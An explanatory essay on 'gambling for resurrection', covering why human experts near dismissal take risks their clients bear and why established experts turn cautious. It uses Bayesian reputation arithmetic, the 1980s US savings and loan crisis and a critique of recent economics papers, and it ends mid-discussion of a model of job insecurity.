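# Gambling for resurrection: why experts close to dismissal take risks that established experts avoid

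## Reputation, dismissal and the origin of the phrase

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risk that is bad for the people who bear the consequences, because only a lucky success can save one's own position. The phrase comes from banking, where economists used it for the owners of American savings institutions that were insolvent in the 1980s but that regulators had left open. The same reasoning applies to people whose jobs depend on their judgement, such as analysts, fund managers, surgeons and consultants. An expert who is about to lose a client has little to lose from another mistake, while an expert whom everyone trusts has a lot to lose and may turn down risks that the client would gladly take.

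An investment adviser's recent recommendations have gone badly, and her client has more or less decided to leave at the end of the year. She can recommend a long shot, such as a small company with one unproven drug, or tell him to keep his money where it is. If he keeps it there, he leaves as planned. If she recommends the long shot and it fails, he loses money and still leaves. If it succeeds, he may decide that he had misjudged her. So the long shot has an upside and almost no downside for her, even when it is unlikely to succeed, and the client bears the losses.

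Clients cannot see an expert's ability, meaning how good her judgement is, so they form an opinion of it from her results. In economic models of this situation, ability usually has two levels, high and low, and the expert's reputation is the probability that observers assign to her having high ability. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) uses this set-up, with surgery as its main application. In each period a surgeon recommends either an operation or conservative care, and everyone sees the outcome.

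The operation is a risky recommendation for the surgeon's reputation, because observers will see it succeed or fail and treat the result as evidence about her. Conservative care is a safe recommendation for her reputation, because its result tells them little or nothing about her, though it can be the worse choice medically. If her reputation falls to the dismissal line, clients stop consulting her or her employer fires her. Few clients write that line down, so she often has to guess where it is.

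A long shot can be good advice if the client stands to gain much more than he could lose. If success brings him a gain G and failure a loss L, the risk is worth taking when its chance of success exceeds L/(G + L), the client's threshold. The threshold is 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal, and 0.75 when the loss would be three times the gain. When the gain would be nine times the loss, the threshold is 0.1, so a one-in-eight chance is worth taking. An expert takes excessive risk when he accepts a chance below the client's threshold. An expert who turns down a 70% chance when the threshold is 0.5 also serves the client badly, though nobody may ever notice.

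### How a result moves a reputation

If observers reason consistently, they revise a reputation by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A reputation of 0.50 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. After each result, observers multiply the odds by the rate at which high-ability experts get that result, divided by the rate at which low-ability experts get it.

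Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that high-ability experts succeed with 80% of their risky recommendations and low-ability experts with 40%. A success then doubles the odds that an expert is high-ability (80/40). A failure divides those odds by three, because high-ability experts fail 20% of the time and low-ability experts 60%. An expert with a reputation of 0.50 therefore moves to odds of 2 to 1 after a success, a reputation of 0.67, or to odds of 1 to 3 after a failure, a reputation of 0.25.

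| Reputation before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, because low-ability experts succeed fairly often and high-ability experts seldom fail. One success and one failure, in either order, lower an expert's reputation from 0.50 to 0.40. She needs two successes to more than make up for one failure.

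From the observers' point of view, results do not raise or lower an expert's reputation on average. Observers who put an expert at 0.50 expect her to succeed 60% of the time (halfway between 80% and 40%). Success takes her to 0.67 and failure to 0.25, and the average of the two, weighted by those odds, is 0.50. The same holds in every row of the table. An expert who knew no more than her observers, and who valued each point of reputation equally, would therefore have no reason to prefer the risky recommendation or to avoid it. The temptation has to come either from a dismissal line that makes some points of reputation worth far more than others, or from something the expert knows and her observers do not.

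The example also assumes that experts of both levels recommend risks equally often, so the recommendation itself reveals nothing about the expert's level. Lukyanov and Vlasova drop that assumption. In their model, observers update their view of the expert twice, first when they hear a risky recommendation and again when they see its outcome. A safe recommendation leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. This is a simplification, since people will eventually question a surgeon who never operates, but it gives the expert a simple choice between keeping their current reputation and letting it change.

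### A thin record and a bad record

A reputation of 0.25 can arise in two ways. A newcomer may start there, because most people who enter the profession turn out to be mediocre and observers know nothing else about him. Or an expert may have started at 0.50 and fallen to 0.25 after a public failure.

In a model with two fixed levels of ability, the difference disappears. Observers carry forward only a single number, the expert's reputation, so two experts at 0.25 will both move to 0.40 after a success. Once ability can take many values, the length of the record also matters. Suppose that what observers know about a newcomer is equivalent to five past cases, two of them successes, while a veteran has a real record of twenty successes in fifty cases. Observers expect each of them to succeed 40% of the time. If each then succeeds in one more case, the newcomer's expected success rate rises to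 50% (three out of six), while the veteran's rises only to 41% (twenty-one out of fifty-one).

One lucky result can establish a newcomer's reputation but will barely help a veteran whom fifty cases have discredited. The veteran needs a success so striking that observers doubt his old record, which gives him a reason to take longer shots. Clients often give a newcomer time, so he may be far from dismissal even with a modest reputation. An early failure could also follow him through a long career, while the veteran may have only one contract left.

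So a finding that young analysts take more or fewer risks than old ones does not test gambling for resurrection. Young analysts have short track records, while the argument is about people with bad records who are close to dismissal.

### Insolvent savings banks

The banking version starts from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and holds assets worth 95. If it plays safe, the owners get nothing. Suppose it can instead take a gamble with a 20% chance of adding 30 to its assets and an 80% chance of losing 20. The gamble loses 10 on average. But if it succeeds, the bank has 125, pays its depositors and leaves 25 for the owners. If it fails, the owners get nothing, as before. The gamble is therefore worth 5 to them on average, while the expected bill for whoever covers the depositors' losses rises from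 5 to 20.

If the same owners had a healthy bank with assets of 130, they would refuse the gamble. Playing safe would leave them 30, while gambling would leave them 20 on average, because they would be losing their own money. The incentive to gamble appears only when the owners' stake has nearly gone. A Los Angeles Times article of August 1989, *S&L Regulatory System Still Flawed*, made this point about deposit insurance in general, saying that "Heads they win; tails the taxpayers lose" applies only at an institution with little or no net worth.

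In the 1980s hundreds of American institutions were in that state. Thrifts, the savings and loan associations and savings banks that financed most home mortgages, had lent for decades at fixed rates while borrowing from depositors at short notice. When interest rates jumped between 1979 and 1981, the industry's net worth at market prices vanished. A federal insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, guaranteed the deposits and charged every thrift the same rate however risky its loans. In 1982 it closed a record number of thrifts but left 201 insolvent ones open, according to Brumbaugh and Carron (1987), in *Thrift Industry Crisis*. By 1986, 468 insolvent thrifts were open. Brumbaugh and Carron traced the trouble to incentives, since owners and managers kept the gains from risk while the insurer bore the losses.

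The argument was therefore in print before the phrase became standard, and it went by various names. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, wrote of "zombie" thrifts and of an industry split into the living and the living dead. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, described "endgame gambles by failing clients" of the state insurance funds in Ohio and Maryland, both of which collapsed in 1985. Romer and Weingast (1991) used the phrase "gambling for resurrection" in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, a chapter from a May 1990 conference. They put it in quotation marks and treated it as a label already in use, so it must be at least a little older, but it is unclear who coined it.

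Romer and Weingast mainly studied why thrifts were allowed to gamble. The thrifts' federal regulator asked Congress for $14 to $15 billion in late 1985 to deal with failing thrifts. Congress delayed, and by 1989 the estimated liabilities had reached $200 billion. Legislators had pressed regulators to go easy on thrifts in their districts. Kane had found similar leniency in Ohio and Maryland, where officials kept tolerating insolvent institutions that were gambling with other people's money, partly because the officials hoped to leave for a better job with their reputations intact.

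Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, listed "gambling on resurrection" among several colourful names for the strategy, including "fourth-quarter football", after the desperate long passes of a team that is losing late in the game. But they doubted that gambling was the right description. They argued that an owner who hopes for a win wants his loans to be repaid, yet many thrift owners did not even have borrowers fill in loan applications. Their explanation was simpler. If the rules let an owner pay himself more than the thrift is worth, he will do that and default, and he needs no luck. This is a good objection to gambling as a full account of what thrifts did in the 1980s. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, raised another when they found that distressed banks mostly cut their risks. Both objections concern how often people act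 on the incentive to gamble, not the logic behind it.

Political scientists applied the idea to heads of state. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed foreign intervention as a problem between a chief executive and the constituents who must judge him while knowing much less than he does. The phrase most naturally fits a leader who is losing a war. If he accepts peace on bad terms, he will lose office. If he fights on, he will probably still lose it, but he has some chance of victory, and soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses from continued fighting.

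### When the stake is a reputation

A leader has something different at stake from a bank owner. A bank owner who wins 30 has the money whatever anyone thinks of how he got it, but an expert whose long shot succeeds benefits only if other people interpret the success in her favour, and they may not.

If observers put the probability that the adviser has high ability at 0.25, and believe that high-ability experts succeed with 80% of such recommendations and low-ability experts with 40%, a success raises that probability to 0.40. But the success of a long shot tends to depend less on ability. If high-ability experts succeed with 12% of long shots and low-ability experts with 10%, a success multiplies her odds by only 1.2, which raises the probability to 0.29, and a failure leaves it almost unchanged. A gamble that depends purely on luck can rescue a bank, but it can't rescue a reputation unless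 observers mistake the luck for skill. An expert who wants to gamble her way back therefore needs a risk whose success looks like good judgement, which leaves her considerably fewer options.

Observers may also draw conclusions from the attempt itself. If low-ability experts recommend long shots twice as often as high-ability ones, the recommendation alone halves the odds that an expert has high ability. An expert at 0.50 drops to 0.33 when she makes it. With the 80% and 40% rates, a success then brings her back to 0.50 and a failure takes her to 0.14, so she can at best return to where she started. Depositors with a government guarantee have no reason to make this inference about their bank, but an adviser's clients do, and how tempting the gamble is depends on whether they make it.

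In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, a risky recommendation succeeds only if conditions are favourable and the client puts effort into carrying it out, and clients try harder for experts they trust. A patient who doubts the surgeon, for example, may skip rehabilitation. Weaker effort lowers a discredited expert's chance of success, but it also makes failure less damaging to their reputation than it would be for a trusted expert, because observers can put some of the blame on the client.

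## Why established experts ask for stronger evidence

As far as her career goes, an expert choosing between a risky and a safe recommendation has to compare what her reputation is worth to her now, what it would be worth after a success and what it would be worth after a failure. Call these V(now), V(success) and V(failure). The safe recommendation leaves her with V(now). A risky one with a chance p of success leaves her, on average, with p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(failure). She does equally well from both when

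p = (V(now) − V(failure)) / (V(success) − V(failure)).

That is her break-even probability. It has the same form as the client's threshold, L/(G + L), but uses her gain and loss instead of the client's.

In the simplest case, there is no dismissal line and every point of reputation is worth the same. In the earlier example, high-ability experts succeed 80% of the time and low-ability experts 40%. An expert with a reputation of 0.50 would lose 0.25 after a failure and gain 0.17 after a success, so her break-even probability of success is 0.25/0.42, or 0.60. At a reputation of 0.35 it is 0.54, and at 0.90 it is 0.76.

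These match the success rates that observers expect from her, which are 0.4 + 0.4r at a reputation of r. They match because her reputation stays the same on average when her chance of success is what observers expect, so she gains on average only when her chance is better than they think.

An expert with a reputation of 0.90 gains little by succeeding because observers already expected her to, while a failure surprises them. If the client's threshold is 0.5, she will turn down a case with a 70% chance of success, although her client would want her to take it. An expert with a reputation of 0.10 has a break-even probability of 0.44, so she will accept a few cases that are slightly more likely to fail than succeed. Experts also become more cautious after a success and bolder after a failure, even if nobody can ever fire them. For an expert who starts at 0.50, a success raises the break-even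 probability to 0.67 and a failure lowers it to 0.50.

### What the expert knows about the case

An expert usually knows more about a case than the people who will judge the result. A surgeon has examined the patient and read the scan, while outsiders learn only whether she operated and how it went. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, represent this knowledge as a private signal, a number that only the expert sees and that is higher when the prospects are better. The expert works out the chance of success from the signal and recommends the risk if that chance reaches her break-even probability. She therefore recommends it whenever the signal reaches a certain cutoff, and they show that there is exactly one cutoff for any given way observers react to results. A more accurate scan doesn't change the surgeon's break-even probability, but it lets her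 reach that probability with a less striking image.

Observers' expectations depend on which cases she chooses. Suppose her cases range evenly from a 25% to a 75% chance of success, and she recommends the risk whenever the chance is above 50%. Her risky recommendations then succeed 62.5% of the time. Observers come to expect that rate, so it becomes her break-even probability, and she should drop every case between 50% and 62.5%. The average chance among the remaining cases is then about 69%, and once observers expect that, she should drop some more. If she cares only about her reputation, and each point of it is worth the same to her, this continues until she recommends no risks.

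In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) explain the higher standard by how observers judge recommendations. The weakest case an adviser is willing to recommend is always worse than her average recommended case, but observers cannot tell the two apart and judge it against the average. She therefore expects to lose reputation by recommending it, which pushes her to raise her standard. Raising it only creates a new weakest case with the same problem, but in their model she also has a stake in the project, which keeps the standard from rising indefinitely. In their numerical example, she gains 0.4 if the project succeeds and loses 0.4 if it fails, where moving from the worst possible reputation to the best is worth 1. At a reputation of 0.50, she requires about a 52.5% chance of success, compared with 50% for the organisation she advises. This distortion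 is much smaller than in the simple benchmark because she has strong reasons besides reputation to back a good project. The model also assumes that she knows no more about her own ability than observers do, since an adviser who does may take too many risks instead.

### Whether clients act on the advice

Clients and committees act on a trusted expert's advice more often. In their one-period model, Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that a risky recommendation is more likely to go ahead when the expert has a better reputation. They give this as one reason established experts are cautious, since a trusted expert's failures are more likely to happen in public.

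Lukyanov and Vlasova's own algebra doesn't support this. Suppose a hospital committee approves 90% of one surgeon's proposals and 30% of another's. The first surgeon is three times as likely to have a public failure and three times as likely to have a public success. A rejected proposal doesn't change either surgeon's reputation. The approval rate therefore multiplies both the expected gain and the expected loss, and cancels out of the break-even probability, as they note later in the paper.

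A revised version, *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026), reaches a different result, that stricter committees make experts more cautious. Its new formula for the expert's payoff leaves out what she still has after the committee rejects her, which amounts to assuming that she loses the whole value of her reputation. Under that assumption, a low approval rate does make experts more cautious, but trusted experts, who get approval more easily, should also ask for weaker evidence, which goes against the paper's main claim. Both effects disappear once the missing term is restored.

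Clients also try harder for experts they trust, which makes a trusted expert's failures more revealing. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, a rewritten version of their surgery paper, prove that client effort does not change how much a success raises an expert's reputation. Suppose that conditions are favourable in 80% of the cases that high-ability surgeons recommend and in 40% of those that low-ability surgeons recommend. If every patient does the rehabilitation properly, a failure lowers the probability that a surgeon has high ability from 0.50 to 0.25. If only half do, a failure lowers it only to 0.43. A success raises it to 0.67 in both cases.

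A trusted surgeon's failures are more revealing, but she need not be more cautious when value is proportional to reputation. Half-hearted patients halve both her chance of success and the success rate that observers expect, so she still needs a 60% chance that conditions are favourable. Effort changes this requirement only if some points of reputation are worth more than others, and the change may be small. If value is the square root of reputation, so that each further point is worth less, full effort raises the required chance by less than one percentage point at a reputation of 0.50. Lukyanov and Vlasova construct cases in which making effort easier for the client stops the expert from recommending anything. Those cases rely on strong aversion to income risk and heavy career concerns, and Lukyanov and Vlasova present them as a possibility, without claiming how common they are.

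### Relative diagnosticity

Under reputational conservatism, an expert's break-even probability rises with her reputation. The formal condition behind this pattern is what Lukyanov and Vlasova call relative diagnosticity. If an expert is exactly at her break-even probability p and her reputation rises slightly, both her gain from a success and her loss from a failure change. Relative diagnosticity holds if these changes, weighted by p and 1 − p, do not make the risky recommendation more attractive. Her new break-even probability is then at least p.

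Stated like this, the condition is nearly the same as the conclusion, because differentiating the break-even equation with respect to reputation shows that the cutoff rises exactly when the condition holds at the cutoff. The theorem is correct, but the main task is to show that real reputations satisfy the condition. In the 2025 version, Lukyanov and Vlasova try to derive it from normally distributed signals but make a sign error. They state that the higher an expert's reputation was before a failure, the lower it is afterward, whereas Bayes' rule implies that it is higher. For example, a failure that lowers one expert's reputation from 0.50 to 0.25 lowers another's from 0.90 to 0.75. In the 2026 version, they assume the condition and only sketch a justification.

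In the benchmark, the condition can still be established without the paper's derivation. If value is proportional to reputation and success rates are fixed, the break-even probability is the success rate that observers expect, which is higher for experts with better reputations. Established experts can need better odds even when a failure costs them less. As reputation rises from 0.75 to 0.90, the cost of a failure falls from 0.25 to 0.15, but the gain from a success falls proportionally more, from 0.11 to 0.05, so the expert at 0.90 needs better odds.

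Lukyanov and Vlasova also give a counterexample, in which the reward for success grows with reputation faster than the penalty for failure. Suppose the penalty is always 0.20, while the reward is 0.11 for an expert with a reputation of 0.20 and 0.29 for one with a reputation of 0.80. The break-even probability of success then falls from 0.65 to 0.41, so the established expert takes more risks.

They assume these gains and losses in their counterexample, without saying what observers would have to believe. Under Bayes' rule with the 80% and 40% rates, such a reversal can't occur if value is proportional to reputation, but it can if there is a prize for reaching the top. Suppose that an expert who reaches 0.90 becomes a star, and that stardom is worth as much as an extra 0.20 of reputation. At 0.85, a success would take her to 0.92, so her break-even probability is only 0.42, compared with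 0.74 without the prize. At 0.92, she would be much more cautious, with a break-even probability of about 0.90, because a failure would end her stardom and a success would add little.

In the ordinary case, Lukyanov and Vlasova predict that experts with high reputations make fewer risky recommendations and succeed more often with those they make. The higher success rate is weak evidence for the theory, because better experts should succeed more often whatever standard they apply. Fewer risky recommendations would be stronger evidence, but only among experts who see similar cases and read them equally well. For example, a surgeon who reads scans better will find more patients whose chances are clearly good, and may therefore operate more often.

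In the original surgery paper, Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest a way to address this problem. Hospitals assign many patients to whichever surgeon is on call, so a researcher could compare similar patients assigned to surgeons of different standing. Lukyanov and Vlasova also predict that a surgeon with a run of early good results will operate less for a while. Testing that prediction is more useful than comparing surgeons, because it means following one person whose skill has not changed.

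### When some points of reputation are worth more than others

Value need not be proportional to reputation. It is convex if each further point of reputation is worth more than the one before, as in a profession where a few stars earn most of the money. It is concave if each further point is worth less, as for someone whose pay rises steadily with reputation but who cares less about each extra dollar. With the 80% and 40% rates, we can use the square of reputation as an example of a convex value and the square root as an example of a concave one.

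| Reputation | Break-even, convex value (square) | Break-even, proportional value | Break-even, concave value (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Convexity lowers the break-even probability at every reputation, because the expert values a rise of ten points more than she minds a fall of ten. Concavity raises it, because she minds the fall more. The difference is large at low reputations and almost zero at high ones, where a single result moves her reputation too little for the curvature to matter much.

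The original surgery paper contains a mistake here. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that value is convex and claim that, under a further condition, the cutoff always rises with reputation. But in outlining the proof they treat convexity as diminishing returns, which is concavity, and in their conclusion they also cite convexity as a reason why failure matters more to established experts. They use convexity correctly elsewhere, when they let observers monitor the client's effort and reason that an expert with a convex value welcomes the extra information and becomes bolder.

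The full proof, in an appendix, has a different problem. Lukyanov and Vlasova define the expert's gain from risk as her prospects after a risky recommendation minus her prospects after a safe one. They argue that, as reputation rises, stronger evidence adds less to each. That doesn't establish that it adds less to the difference. Even if it did, the cutoff depends on the size of the gain, not on how quickly it grows with the evidence. As reputation rises, the gain could grow more slowly with the evidence and still be larger at every level of evidence.

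The conclusion may still be true. In the table, the break-even probability rises with reputation in every column, most steeply when value is convex, where it goes from 0.27 to 0.74. So convexity can widen the gap between experts with low and high reputations while making all of them bolder, which means that established experts with convex value are cautious only relative to those with low reputations.

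In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova instead assume that the expert's pay is proportional to her reputation and that she is averse to income risk, which makes the value of reputation concave. They prove that if the value were proportional or convex, she would release every favourable assessment that a client was willing to act on. In *Paying for Failure*, a proportional value is enough to make her cautious, because assessments vary in strength and observers can mistake a weak case for an average one. In *Endogenous Vindication* every favourable assessment is equally strong, so she expects exactly the success rate that observers expect, and only her aversion to income risk makes her cautious.

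### When a secure reputation makes an expert bolder

Established experts avoid risks that experts close to dismissal take, though many people would expect the opposite. A surgeon with thirty good years behind her can keep her job after a bad operation that might end a beginner's career, so it may seem that she should be the one to take risks.

The benchmark leaves this out because a break-even probability depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, not on their size. An expert with a reputation of 0.99 would lose 0.02 after a failure and gain 0.005 after a success. Both changes are trivial, but the loss is about four times the gain, so if she cares only about her reputation, she will insist on at least an 80% chance of success. Caring more about her reputation doesn't change this threshold, because doubling its value doubles both the loss and the gain.

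A surgeon would probably not turn down a good operation over such small stakes. Suppose she also cares a little about the patient, so that a success adds 0.1 to her payoff and a failure subtracts 0.1, on a scale where her whole reputation is worth 1. For the patient, the operation is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.5. The surgeon's break-even probability is now 0.57 at a reputation of 0.50 and about 0.64 at 0.85, but falls to 0.53 at 0.99, where her career stakes are almost zero and her concern for the patient is unchanged. The most cautious surgeon has a high reputation that a single failure could still damage badly.

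The same thing happens in the model of Lukyanov and colleagues. The effect of career concerns is proportional to r(1 − r), among other factors, where r is the adviser's reputation, so it vanishes as r approaches 0 or 1. With other reputations in their numerical example, the adviser requires a chance of success of 50.4% at 0.10, 52.5% at 0.50 and 51.5% at 0.90. Advisers at 0.10 and 0.90 both recommend the risk in about 48% of cases. Those recommendations succeed 57% of the time at 0.10 and 69% at 0.90, only because the second adviser is more likely to be good at the job. A researcher who saw only the success rates could easily mistake this for reputational conservatism.

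In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova show that, under conditions in which career risk shrinks as reputation rises, the expert withholds advice when her reputation is below some level and gives it when her reputation is above that level. This is the reverse of the pattern they set out to explain in the earlier papers. They also construct an example in which an expert with a modest reputation gives advice, succeeds, and rises into a middle range where she stops because she has more to protect, while experts with still higher reputations give advice again.

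An expert can also fail without harm to her career if she has more reputation than she needs. Suppose a surgeon's diary is full whenever her reputation is 0.70 or higher. At 0.90, a failure would lower her reputation to 0.75 and her diary would stay full, so she can do what is best for the patient. At 0.75, a failure would lower it to 0.50 and she would lose patients, while a success would bring her no more, so for the sake of her career she should refuse every risk. A surgeon who starts at 0.90 is in this position after one failure.

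## What changes when dismissal is near

So far, a failure has only lowered the expert's reputation. Suppose now that her employer will review her after the next case and fire her if her reputation is then below 0.40. As before, a success doubles observers' odds that she has high ability, and a failure divides them by three. Her payoff is 1 plus her reputation if she keeps the job and 0 if she loses it.

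An expert with a reputation of 0.35 who plays safe will still be at 0.35 at the review and will lose her job. She also loses it if she recommends a risk that fails, but if the risk succeeds, she reaches 0.52 and stays. V(now) and V(failure) are both 0, so her break-even probability is 0 and she would recommend a case with a 5% chance of success. The same is true at any reputation from 0.25 up to the dismissal line of 0.40, because one success from 0.25 is just enough to reach the line.

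Just above the dismissal line, the incentive reverses. An expert at 0.50 keeps 1.50 by playing safe. A failure lowers her to 0.25 and gets her dismissed, while a success raises her to 0.67, which is worth 1.67. She therefore needs a 90% chance of success (1.50/1.67) to break even on a risky case, compared with 60% without the line. She will turn down a case with an 85% chance of success, although her client would accept anything above 50%.

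From 0.67 upwards, one failure no longer gets her dismissed. The extra 1 appears in all three values and cancels out, so the earlier benchmark applies again. Below 0.25, one success is not enough to save her job. An expert at 0.20 would rise only to 0.33 and still be dismissed, so her career gives her no reason to prefer either recommendation.

| Reputation now | After a success | After a failure | Break-even, no line | Break-even, line at 0.40 |
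|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.48 | none (dismissal either way) |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Two experts with reputations of 0.39 and 0.41 have almost the same record but will behave in opposite ways, so a study that groups them as "low-reputation experts" may find no effect. The second expert's caution depends on how much she values the job apart from her reputation. If that value were 5 instead of 1, an expert at 0.50 would want a 97% chance of success before taking a risk. If it were 0, she would want a 75% chance.

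### A heavier penalty for failure makes experts more cautious

The threat of losing the job after a failure doesn't explain the gambling at 0.35. Let a be V(now) − V(failure) and b be V(success) − V(failure), so that the break-even probability is a/b. Since success leaves the expert better off than she is now, a is smaller than b. An extra penalty k for failure lowers V(failure) by k, which adds k to both a and b. The break-even probability becomes (a + k)/(b + k), and the increase is

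(a + k)/(b + k) − a/b = k(b − a) / (b(b + k)),

which is always positive. For the expert at 0.50, a is 0.25 and b is 0.42. Dismissal takes away the 1.25 that she would otherwise have had after a failure, and (0.25 + 1.25)/(0.42 + 1.25) is the 0.90 in the table.

She will gamble only if something lowers V(now), the value of playing safe. Suppose that an expert at 0.50 who plays safe has a probability q of losing her job, perhaps because a new manager wants to see results. Her break-even probability falls to 0.90 × (1 − q). It reaches her client's threshold of 0.5 when q is 44%, and if q is higher, she takes too much risk. The threat has this effect only if a success can remove it. If the hospital may close her whole department whatever she does, all three values shrink in proportion and her break-even probability stays at 0.90.

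### Deadlines, rising standards and silence

A review date makes playing safe dangerous for an expert who is below the line, and how much risk she takes depends on how long she has left. Suppose an expert at 0.30 needs one success, and a failure would drop her to 0.13, where she would need three more successes and have too few cases left to get them. With one case left, she takes it whatever its chances. With two left, and chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, she takes the first only if it offers at least 50%, because that is the average chance for the second. With three left, she wants about 62% from the first. Reckless advice should therefore cluster just before reviews, and an expert with a bad record but plenty of time may look quite sensible.

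A rising standard can also make risk worthwhile for an expert who was safe. An expert at 0.45 has a break-even probability of 0.89 while the line is at 0.40. If her employer announces that the line will be at 0.50 by the next review, she will be dismissed if she plays safe, but one success would take her to 0.62, so her break-even probability drops to 0.

The third route is silence, if clients come to distrust an expert who never commits to anything. If each safe recommendation multiplied her odds by 0.8, an expert at 0.42 would fall to 0.37 after playing safe once, and lose the job without having made a visible mistake.

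### Observers who expect the gamble

All this assumes that observers treat a desperate expert's success like any other expert's. For a success to raise the probability that she has high ability from 0.35 to 0.40, the odds must rise from 0.54 to 0.67, so high-ability experts must be at least 1.24 times as likely to succeed as low-ability ones. With success rates of 80% and 40%, they are twice as likely. But those rates describe experts who choose their cases with some judgement, so they don't apply to an expert who would back anything.

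Suppose some of the risky recommendations made by experts with a given reputation are blind gambles, which succeed 30% of the time regardless of the expert's ability. The rest succeed at the usual rates, 80% for high-ability experts and 40% for low-ability experts. Both groups gamble equally often, and observers cannot tell which recommendations are gambles. If half of them are, high-ability experts succeed 55% of the time and low-ability experts 35%, so a success multiplies the odds that an expert has high ability by only 1.57, instead of 2.

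| Reputation | How much likelier a success must be from high ability | Largest share of blind gambles at which a success still saves the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.04 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 1.24 | 81% |
| 0.30 | 1.56 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0% |

Gambling can save an expert's job only if it is rare enough. If experts at 0.30 gambled with three-quarters of their recommendations, a success would save none of them, and anyone who minded harming the client even slightly would stop. If none of them gambled, a success would save them, so they would start. At a share of about 52%, a success leaves an expert exactly at the dismissal threshold. The employer is then indifferent between keeping and firing her, and may keep some of those who succeed and fire others.

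This limit is weak for an expert at 0.35. She can back every hopeless case and a success will still save her job, unless more than four-fifths of her recommendations are blind gambles. Suspicion is a much stronger constraint on experts far below the line.

A client who can accept or reject each recommendation can protect himself better. At 0.35, recommendations based on judgement succeed 54% of the time on average, and blind gambles succeed 30% of the time. A client who needs a 50% chance of success should stop following the expert's advice once more than one recommendation in six is a blind gamble. This protects patients and hospital committees, who can refuse an operation, more than investors, who do not approve each trade and can only withdraw their money.

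*Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015) models unskilled fund managers who can imitate skilled ones at some cost to themselves. Managers with middling reputations work to improve them, and stars exploit theirs. Below a certain reputation, a manager falls into what Di Maggio calls a reputation trap: investors entrust no more capital to him, so he has no results to show and no way to recover. This is harsher than the zone below 0.25, where an expert with several cases left could still recover with two successes in a row. A manager who expects to fall into the trap has to gamble beforehand, while he still has other people's money.

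### A claim that caution rises everywhere above the line

Lukyanov and Vlasova extend the surgery model with a dismissal line, a fixed level of reputation below which a surgeon gets no more patients and her career is worth 0. They conclude that the strength of evidence she requires still rises with reputation everywhere above the line, with at most a kink at the reputation from which a failure would bring her exactly to the line.

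The example contradicts this. The break-even probability climbs from 0.89 at the line to 0.93 just below 0.67, then drops to 0.67 at that point because a failure no longer leads to her dismissal. Their model will also have a drop like this whenever the job is still worth something to a surgeon who is right on the line.

Under one proposed condition, an expert near the line should take more risk than she would without a line if a success would raise her value far above its level at the line, relative to how far above that level she already is. An expert exactly at the line, 0.40, is not above that level at all, and a success would raise her value by 0.17, so the condition implies that she should gamble. But her break-even probability is 0.89, compared with 0.56 without the line. The condition leaves out the value of the job itself, here 1.40, which she would lose if she failed.

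In their model, a surgeon above the dismissal line stays above it if she plays safe. Dismissal therefore works as a heavier penalty for failure, and its direct effect is to make her more careful. The line might also push her the other way, by spoiling later opportunities and so making her current position less valuable. But this is a different argument from theirs, and the effect would have to outweigh the loss of the whole job.

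A corollary has a similar error. Lukyanov and Vlasova claim that a failure is more likely to end the career of an expert with a better reputation, because patients try harder for her and her failure is more revealing. But in the example, a failure ends the career of every expert with a reputation between 0.40 and 0.67 and of none above that range. The same is true of their own worked case with two possible signals, where a failure multiplies every expert's odds by the same number, so the expert with the better reputation still has the better one afterwards.

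They assert in their proof that the effect of the patients' effort outweighs the better expert's head start, which can happen over a short range. If only half of a surgeon's patients do their rehabilitation, a failure lowers her reputation from 0.50 to 0.43 and she keeps her job. If all the patients of a surgeon at 0.60 do theirs, a failure lowers her to 0.33 and she loses it. But this requires patients to double their effort in response to a 0.10 difference in reputation, and a surgeon at 0.90 will still be at 0.75 after a failure even if all her patients do their rehabilitation.

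### Workers who slow down or speed up what others learn

The employer in the example follows a fixed rule, but in *Job Insecurity*, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski (2020) let the employer choose when to fire. Neither the firm nor the worker knows at first whether he suits the job, and both learn from what he produces. He earns a fixed wage for as long as he stays. At every moment he picks an action somewhere between low and high. Higher actions produce more on average and reveal sooner whether he is a good match. Higher actions are no harder for him, and the firm sees which action he picks, but it cannot commit in advance to keeping or firing him.

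A secure worker picks the lowest action because it reveals the least about him. He earns his full wage today, but bad news may one day end it, so his prospects worsen on average. The firm's opinion of him does not change on average, for the same reason that reputations did not in the earlier arithmetic. His prospects can therefore worsen on average only if bad news hurts him more than good news helps, so he prefers less news.

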